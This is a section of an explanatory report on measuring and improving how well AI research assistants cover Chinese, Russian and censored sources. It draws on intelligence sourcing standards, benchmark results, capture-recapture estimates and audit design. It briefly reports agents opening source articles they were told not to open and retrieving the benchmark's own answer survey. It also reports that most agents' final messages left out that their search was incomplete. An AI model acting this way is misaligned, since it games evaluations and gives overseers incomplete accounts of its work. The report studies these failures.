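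Separate indexes can have the same gaps, since Baidu's encyclopedia and WeChat's official accounts have each blocked both Google and Bing. Two assistants, one using Google and the other Bing, could therefore both find no evidence of a programme, whether or not it exists, because their indexes lack the same pages. A better second opinion would come from a different kind of search, such as asking a colleague with a WeChat account to look or consulting a specialist in Taipei.

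### What the sourcing standards require

US intelligence agencies have rules against several of these errors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues them as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the quality of analysis, and ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* defers to ICD 203 on analytic bias, so the older standards apply to AI-assisted work too.

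| Requirement | What a research assistant can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the source behind each judgment (ICD 206) | Attach a citation to every claim | Ensure that every citation is real and supports the claim |
| Cite the most original suitable source (ICD 206) | Follow a reprint back to an open original | Open an original behind a login or a block |
| Describe source quality, including possible deception (ICD 203) | Identify the publisher and its owner | See which competing posts a censor deleted |
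| Explain which sources meaningfully corroborate each other (ICD 206) | Compare wording and dates | Recognise copies of an original it cannot find |
| Keep a record of web sources that may change (ICD 206) | Save each page it opens | Save a page that vanished before it arrived |
| Use all relevant available information and identify critical gaps (ICD 203) | List the pages it failed to open | List relevant pages that never came up |
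| Express likelihood and explain uncertainty (ICD 203) | Use the required terms | Know how much its search missed |

An AI research assistant can meet most of the requirements about a report's form, such as putting the main message first, separating evidence from assumptions and setting out alternative hypotheses, often faster than a person can. It has the most trouble with requirements that depend on sources it did not find.

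ICD 203 requires analysis to use "all relevant information available", which leaves some room for interpretation. A page that nobody in the agency can open arguably isn't available, so leaving it out breaks no rule, but a page that an assistant missed is clearly available if a Chinese-speaking colleague could have opened it in a minute. ICD 203 also requires analytic offices to work with collectors to get access to missing information, which an assistant could suggest but people would have to arrange.

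A citation list records the sources an analyst used but doesn't show where else the analyst looked. ICD 206 forbids background references whose only purpose is to show the scope of the research, so an analyst can't use them to list ten Chinese databases that returned nothing. The source summary statement is a better place for this information. It is a short account of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and ICD 206 strongly encourages it but does not require it.

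ICD 203 also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which depends partly on the quantity and quality of the sources. It bars analysts from stating both in one sentence. If a search with poor coverage finds nothing, an analyst could write: "The province is unlikely to run such a programme. Confidence in this judgment is low because most city websites did not open." An assistant could write the same if it kept a record of its failed attempts.

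ODNI signed a newer standard, ICS 206-01, in December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The new standard covers how to cite generative AI and calls on agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. According to Pangea Research, which quotes the standard at length, analysts must give enough detail about an AI tool for readers to judge its contribution. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also state who created the data and what the provider changed. This would help a reader spot a state news story that came through a commercial database.

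Agencies are still working out how to apply these rules. The Cipher Brief reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, has called for an update to ICD 203 to clarify who owns the analysis. The directives do not bind think tanks or newspapers, but either could adopt the source summary statement with little effort.

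### What analysts missed before AI

Analysts also missed foreign-language sources before they had AI. In *Debating Open Source*, Favere (2024), who spent 15 years at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor, describes a perceived bias against open sources among analysts who also have access to secrets. She cites a RAND study that found agencies often treated public information as a separate specialty rather than as a foundation for all their work. Her colleagues had long debated how to use experts' knowledge to find gaps in collection on a large scale.

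The strongest evidence for AI comes from Sable Spear, a 2019 US operation that looked for people and companies in the illegal Chinese fentanyl trade. A contractor, Rhombus Power, searched mostly internet and dark-web data and used generative AI to summarise the evidence. Bajak reports that the operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious business than human-only analysis did. Brian Drake, who coordinated the project, said this would have been impossible without AI. Bajak does not report how many of the extra leads proved correct or how many came from Chinese-language pages, so the result is better evidence that the operation found more leads than that those leads were accurate.

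Translation also gives analysts access to material they could not otherwise read. The CIA's chief technology officer told Fortune (2024) that the agency uses AI tools to process large amounts of foreign-language text and video. Few offices have a reader for every language they might need, and Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that buyouts and early retirements have left US agencies with fewer experienced analysts. An assistant that finds a third of the relevant Russian sources is a large improvement for an office with no Russian speaker.

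The empty-search formula supports this argument. Suppose an analyst who reads no Chinese has a 5% chance of finding evidence of the programme by hand. An empty search would lower the probability that the programme exists only from 50% to 49%. With an assistant that has a 30% chance of finding evidence, an empty search would lower it to 41%, so the analyst would learn more. The assistant does harm only if the analyst overestimates its coverage, or if the agency uses it to replace people who would have found more.

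An agency can keep people who know the language and use the assistant to widen their reading, which gives it both reach and specialist knowledge. Favere describes a debate over whether open-source work should centre on data analysis or on linguistic, cultural and historical expertise. For closed systems the two depend on each other, because someone has to know that a city's transport bureau posts on WeChat to notice that the assistant never searched there.

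### Whether coverage bias has caused a known failure

None of the official and first-hand accounts discussed here describes an intelligence or policy failure traced to an AI assistant's coverage of foreign-language or censored sources. The errors in the benchmarks and audits are real, but they occurred in tests rather than in government decisions.

Such a failure would be hard to trace. Investigators would need a log of the search, and they would have to find the missing source, show that the assistant could have reached it, and establish that it would have changed the judgment. Much of the relevant analysis is also secret. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that the selection effects of digital tools rarely show up as immediate error. He writes about analytic software in general, not foreign-language search, and says agencies can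 still reduce the danger before it causes large-scale failures.

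## Measuring what a search missed, and searching better

An analyst whose search finds nothing needs to know how likely it was to find relevant sources if they existed, which depends on its coverage. Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy. A reader can check accuracy by comparing each claim with its source, but measuring coverage requires knowing how many relevant sources exist, and nobody has a complete list. Systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a question, have the same problem. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* explains that the share of studies found stays uncertain until someone has screened every record. Nobody will ever screen the whole open web, so the coverage of a web search stays uncertain too.

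### Known-document tests

The simplest way to estimate how much a search missed is to check it against a short list of documents that the tester has already collected without the assistant's help. The tester gives the assistant the research task without naming the documents, then counts how many it finds. If it finds 12 of 30, its estimated coverage is 40%.

Environmental scientists routinely test their searches this way. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, the reviewers listed 30 important articles. Their final search terms found 25 of them in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. The terms missed two, and the database lacked the other three. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar brought the total to 29, or 97%. The search probably found a smaller share of the literature as a whole, because the team had revised its search terms to retrieve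 the articles on the list. A fairer test would use a second list that the team had not used to write the search terms.

This kind of test can also reveal language gaps. In *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, a plan for a review of farmland emissions, English searches on Google Scholar missed a thesis. A web page for the thesis contained all the search words but did not rank among the first 300 results. The team thought its German searches might still find the thesis.

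The result depends on where the list came from. If the tester finds the documents through Google, an assistant that uses Google will score well. For the Sichuan request, a better list would come from a local consultant's files or from the city rules that officials cite in other documents.

A tester can also plant documents in a fixed collection, as *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* did with translated evidence. Planting them on the live web is less useful because it mostly shows how quickly search engines pick up new pages. Invented pages could also mislead other people.

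If people have labelled every document in a collection, the true number of relevant documents is known. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) used ten such collections, including court opinions and medical papers, and asked agents to find every document that met a condition. The relevant documents made up about 4–8% of each collection. The table gives results for random halves of the collections, with the cost of one pass over all ten.

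| System | Relevant documents found | Share of its results that were relevant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, made to read every document | 80.8% | 43.5% | $29 |

The agents did much better when the researchers gave them only 100 documents, half of them relevant, so finding relevant documents was harder than judging them. The two larger GPT models read a small sample, wrote rules to filter the rest, and never saw most of the documents. They found 80–84% of the relevant documents when searching a tenth of each collection, but only 48–53% when searching the full collections. Claude usually divided the documents among many copies of a smaller model, which found more but cost more.

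The GPT agents' final message acknowledged that the search was incomplete in 16 of 200 runs, while Claude's did so in 72 of 100. An analyst should therefore not assume that a search was complete just because the assistant mentioned no gaps.

### Comparison with a specialist's bibliography

A specialist's bibliography provides a longer list of known documents. The tester gives the assistant the specialist's question and the same cut-off date, then counts how many of the specialist's sources it finds.

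The length of the assistant's answer can distort this comparison. *ReportBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's deep research agent recalled only 3.3% of the references in published surveys, but the agent listed only about ten references per report. Even a perfect list of ten would cover only a tenth of a bibliography of 100. Asking for a longer list can raise coverage without improving the search. *TaxoBench* found that newer agents retrieved more of the experts' papers mainly by listing more papers, and a smaller share of their lists was relevant. A fair test should ask for every relevant source and report both the share of relevant sources found and the share of listed sources that are relevant.

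The assistant may also find the bibliography itself. In *TaxoBench*, agents retrieved the survey they were supposed to match in 119 of 504 runs. Li and colleagues told agents in *DeepResearch Bench II* not to open the source articles, but agents sometimes opened them anyway. An unpublished bibliography would avoid the problem.

Specialists miss sources too. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) compared Elicit, an AI tool for finding research, with the searches behind four expert reviews. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches found 94.5%. But Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the experts had missed, and both percentages count those studies in the total.

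Lau and Golder also checked why Elicit missed studies. It did not find 91 of the experts' studies, but 76 of these were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches. Elicit considered only the 500 studies it ranked most relevant, so most of these misses came from the search or the ranking. It found another 34 studies but wrongly screened them out. An audit of Chinese sources needs the same breakdown, because adding a search engine will not help if the assistant already found the page and screened it out.

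### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of relevant documents from the overlap between two searches. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to literature searches, and *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) uses it to estimate how complete the bibliographies of literature reviews are.

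Suppose an assistant finds 40 relevant sources, a specialist finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The assistant found 10 of the specialist's 50, or 20%. If those 50 are typical of all the relevant sources, the assistant also found 20% of the total, so the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. In general:

estimated total = A × B / M

A and B are the numbers of sources each searcher found, and M is the number of sources both found. In this example, they found 80 different sources between them and missed about 120. The assistant's coverage is 20% and the specialist's is 25%.

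With only ten shared sources, chance has a large effect. Webster and Kemp give a corrected formula for the number that both searchers missed:

missed = (A − M + 1) × (B − M + 1) / M

This gives 31 × 41 / 10, or about 127, for an estimated total of 207. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 54, so one standard deviation either side is roughly 153 to 261 sources. The assistant's coverage could easily be anywhere from 15% to 26%.

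The method worked reasonably well in a test where the total was known. *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction* listed 24 articles. A database search found 12 of them, following citations found 17, and the two methods together found 20. Both methods therefore found the same nine articles, and the simple formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 17 / 9, or about 23. This is slightly low, perhaps because two of the four missing articles were in no database and neither method could easily find them.

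The formula assumes that every source is equally easy to find and that one searcher's success does not affect the other's. Searches for Chinese and Russian sources often break these assumptions. In each invented case below, the assistant finds 40 sources and the specialist finds 50.

| Situation | True total | Shared sources | Estimated total | Estimated coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
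| Assumptions hold | 200 | 10 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Both favour easy sources | 200 | 22 | 91 | 44% | 20% |
| Each favours a different language | 200 | 7 | 286 | 14% | 20% |
| Neither can see a walled platform | 300 | 10 | 200 | 20% | 13% |

In the case with easy sources, 50 of the 200 sources are easy to find and 150 are hard. The assistant finds 30 easy and 10 hard sources, and the specialist finds 35 easy and 15 hard. They share about 21 easy sources (30 × 35 / 50) but only one hard one (10 × 15 / 150). The large overlap makes both searches look far more complete than they are.

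When each searcher favours a different language, the estimated total is too high rather than too low. Suppose there are 100 sources each in English and Chinese. The assistant finds 30 English and 10 Chinese sources, and the specialist finds 10 and 40. They share only three English and four Chinese sources, so the combined estimate is 40 × 50 / 7, or about 286, when the true total is 200. Estimating each language separately fixes this, since 30 × 10 / 3 and 10 × 40 / 4 both equal 100. In practice, an overlap of three or four sources would be too small for a reliable estimate.

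No calculation can correct for posts on a walled platform that neither searcher can see. If there are 100 such posts, the two lists look exactly as they would if the posts did not exist. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every estimate of this kind depends on an assumption about the items on no list, which nobody can test from the lists alone. They recommend giving no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption.

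The estimated number of articles a search missed can depend heavily on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers estimated this number with two models. For the first review, one model gave 82 and the other gave 127. For the second, they gave 140 and 188.

Using more than two searchers can help. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, built a related estimator into software that helps reviewers decide when to stop. The estimator performed well in simulations on several datasets. They also note that the common rule of stopping after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row often misses many relevant ones. Their method works within a fixed collection, so it cannot account for documents outside it.

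Overlap can also show the relative size of two search indexes, as Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation* explains. Suppose 30% of a random sample of Google's Chinese pages are also in Baidu's index, and 10% of a random sample of Baidu's are in Google's. Both percentages describe the same shared pages, so Baidu's index of Chinese pages must be three times as large as Google's. It is hard for outsiders to draw a random sample, because search results favour long documents and high-ranking pages.

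### An audit for Chinese and Russian subjects

A sound audit would start with questions that specialists write in Chinese or Russian, using the terms officials use, because questions translated from English tend to ask about subjects that English-language media already cover. The questions should concern policy, such as a city's budget or a ministry's licensing rules, and include both routine and sensitive subjects. The right answer to some should be "no", because search systems have particular trouble with such questions.

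A person who reads the language should do the same tasks as the assistant, first with only the open web and then with the accounts and subscriptions a specialist would have. The difference between the two results shows how much walled platforms and closed databases add. Evaluators can then compare the assistant's result with each.

The auditors should run each question in English and in the source language, and from both the user's country and the country being studied. They should repeat each run because, as Żatuchin warns, identical prompts can produce different answers. Running each combination of language and location three times would mean 12 runs per question, or 360 per assistant for 30 questions.

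Auditors need a log of every run that records the searches, their languages, the results and the pages the assistant opened or failed to open. They can count missing sources without a log, but can seldom tell why those sources are missing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents themselves should track which of the necessary languages they have searched and read. The following checks use the log and, made in order, show where most sources were lost.

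| Check on a missing source | Likely cause if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does its address open from the assistant's network? | A login, block or deletion |
| Does a search for its exact title find it? | The search engine has not indexed it |
| Did it appear in the assistant's results? | A poor query, the wrong language or a low rank |
| Did the assistant open it? | Poor selection |
| Did the report use it? | Poor reading, or a preference for other sources |

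The auditors should then calculate coverage separately by language, platform and state control. An overall figure of 40% could hide 70% coverage of state media and 10% coverage of residents' posts. Each group needs enough documents for a useful comparison. If an assistant finds 40 of 100 independent documents, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The margin is wider if many of the documents come from one website, because blocking that site can make them all unavailable to the assistant.

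The human reader is probably the largest expense. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, two people took 13 and 15 hours to search for and select studies on a dental question. At the average of 14 hours, 30 questions would take one reader 420 hours, more than ten working weeks. Making checklists of facts from existing expert articles takes less time. Li and colleagues spent just over 400 hours of expert time on 132 tasks, about three hours per task.

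### Searching in the source language and translating queries

The easiest remedy is to ask the assistant to search in the source language. For the Sichuan request, an analyst could tell it to find the official Chinese name of the scheme, search for the cities' rules under that name, and list all its queries. The list would at least show whether the assistant followed the instruction.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In *CocoonBench*, successful agents tended to switch sooner to a language the search required, but asking the whole question in that language barely helped. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model that can read a language will not necessarily search well in it. Training may help more than instructions, and *MARS* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents for learning when to switch to documents in another language.

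Some languages have little material online. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), 55% of Google searches in Basque and 31% in Kazakh returned nothing, while every English search returned results. The study did not include Chinese or Russian, which have far more pages than Basque or Kazakh. An assistant researching Kazakhstan may need to search in Russian as well as Kazakh.

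Translating queries has better experimental support, but translation quality matters. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) tested searches of English scientific papers for the sources of claims in German and French. Translating the claims into English with Llama 3 70B, a large language model, improved the results for both languages. A much smaller translation model improved the French results but slightly worsened the German ones. The benefit could differ for an analyst translating English queries into Chinese, because the direction is reversed and the scripts are different.

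The assistant can also add related terms to a query, or write an imaginary document and search for real ones that resemble it. For the Sichuan request, it could draft a short notice in the wording Chinese officials use, which might contain the phrase 以奖代补 even though the analyst never used it. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) found that such methods can help most in languages where search starts out worst. Results were still especially poor when the query and the documents were in different scripts, so these methods do not fully solve the problem for English questions about Chinese or Russian sources.

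These methods require only a few extra model calls and searches. Their main risk is that a wrong term in the imaginary notice will misdirect the search, so someone who reads Chinese should check important terms.

### Adding search engines and platform connectors

Adding Baidu or Yandex could help an assistant find pages that Google and Bing lack. It is uncertain how much this would help, because the comparison of Baidu with Bing's Chinese version did not measure how many sources each engine found. Baidu and Yandex are both censored, so an assistant should use them alongside a foreign engine.

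Connectors are programs that let an assistant search a particular service. Mario advertises a WeChat connector that covers 40 channels in all. He recommends recording each article's account name, date and original Chinese wording, which is useful advice for any connector. Before buying one, an organisation should test it on a list of known WeChat articles.

Access can also create legal problems. A platform's terms may forbid automated collection of pages that a person is allowed to read. Posts can contain personal data, which both Chinese and EU law protect. Using another person's account or a Chinese server to avoid a block adds risks, especially for researchers and contacts inside China, where the amended anti-espionage law may apply. An organisation should get legal advice before automating such access, and should not ask local contacts to take the risk for it.

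A person with a WeChat account can avoid some of these problems by following the relevant official accounts directly. According to ChinaTalk, WeChat offers a full translation at the top of each article, though the quality is mediocre compared with ChatGPT's. The translation is still good enough for an analyst who reads no Chinese to notice an important article and ask for a better translation.

If an organisation can lawfully download a whole collection, such as all the notices on a provincial website, it may not need to search. In *MExAS*, a cheap model that read every document found almost as many relevant ones as Claude Opus 5.5, at less than a tenth of the cost. More than half of the documents the cheap model selected were irrelevant, so a stronger model or a person would have to check them.

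### Archives of censored material and labels for state media

Some deleted sources can still be found in archives. When a link fails or the subject is sensitive, an assistant could search the Wayback Machine and China Digital Times, a California-based website that republishes material Chinese censors have removed.

Such archives tend to hold posts that somebody noticed before they were deleted. They are more likely to include a famous essay than a truck operator's complaint, and they may contain a much higher share of critical posts than the original discussion did. An analyst can therefore use them to show that a complaint existed, but not to estimate how common such complaints were. Republishing a deleted post can infringe copyright or expose its writer, so an organisation may need to keep its copies private.

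Labels for state-controlled outlets would address a different problem. Many answers in the Demos test used a Russian outlet's narrative without mentioning where it came from. A label could supply this information without removing a source the analyst may need.

Existing lists of state media would make labels easy to add, but using the same label for every outlet would mislead. One such list includes both the BBC and Xinhua, so each label should state who owns the outlet and how much the government controls it. A list of web addresses will also miss state media articles reprinted on commercial sites, which the assistant would have to trace by comparing wording and dates. Labels seem unlikely to make the models more accurate, since even blocking known propaganda sites did not clearly do so in GDI's test. In Europe, sanctions on some Russian outlets may also limit what a company can show its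 users.

### Review by someone who reads the language

The strongest evidence supports human searching. In the dental study, ChatGPT's deep research agent took 19 minutes and found 11 of the 23 relevant articles found by the manual search. It selected 13 articles in total, two of which the researchers judged irrelevant or nonexistent. Elicit also found far fewer studies than the experts did, but it added 11 that they had missed, which is a good reason to use both. None of these studies tested Chinese or Russian sources, where a human searcher's advantage could be larger because of logins and unfamiliar terms.

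A reader can also find changes in wording by comparing a translation with the original. When 36Kr translated ChinaTalk's article on AI companions, it changed "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall", which removed the reference to internet censorship. A source count would miss this change because the link works and the translation is real.

An office that lacks the resources for a full second search could ask a reader for an hour or two. The reader should spend that time correcting the Chinese search terms, looking at the failed pages and searching the one or two platforms where local people discuss the subject, rather than checking every citation. For the Sichuan request, the reader would look for truck operators' complaints about late payments and check whether the cities' transport bureaus had answered them.
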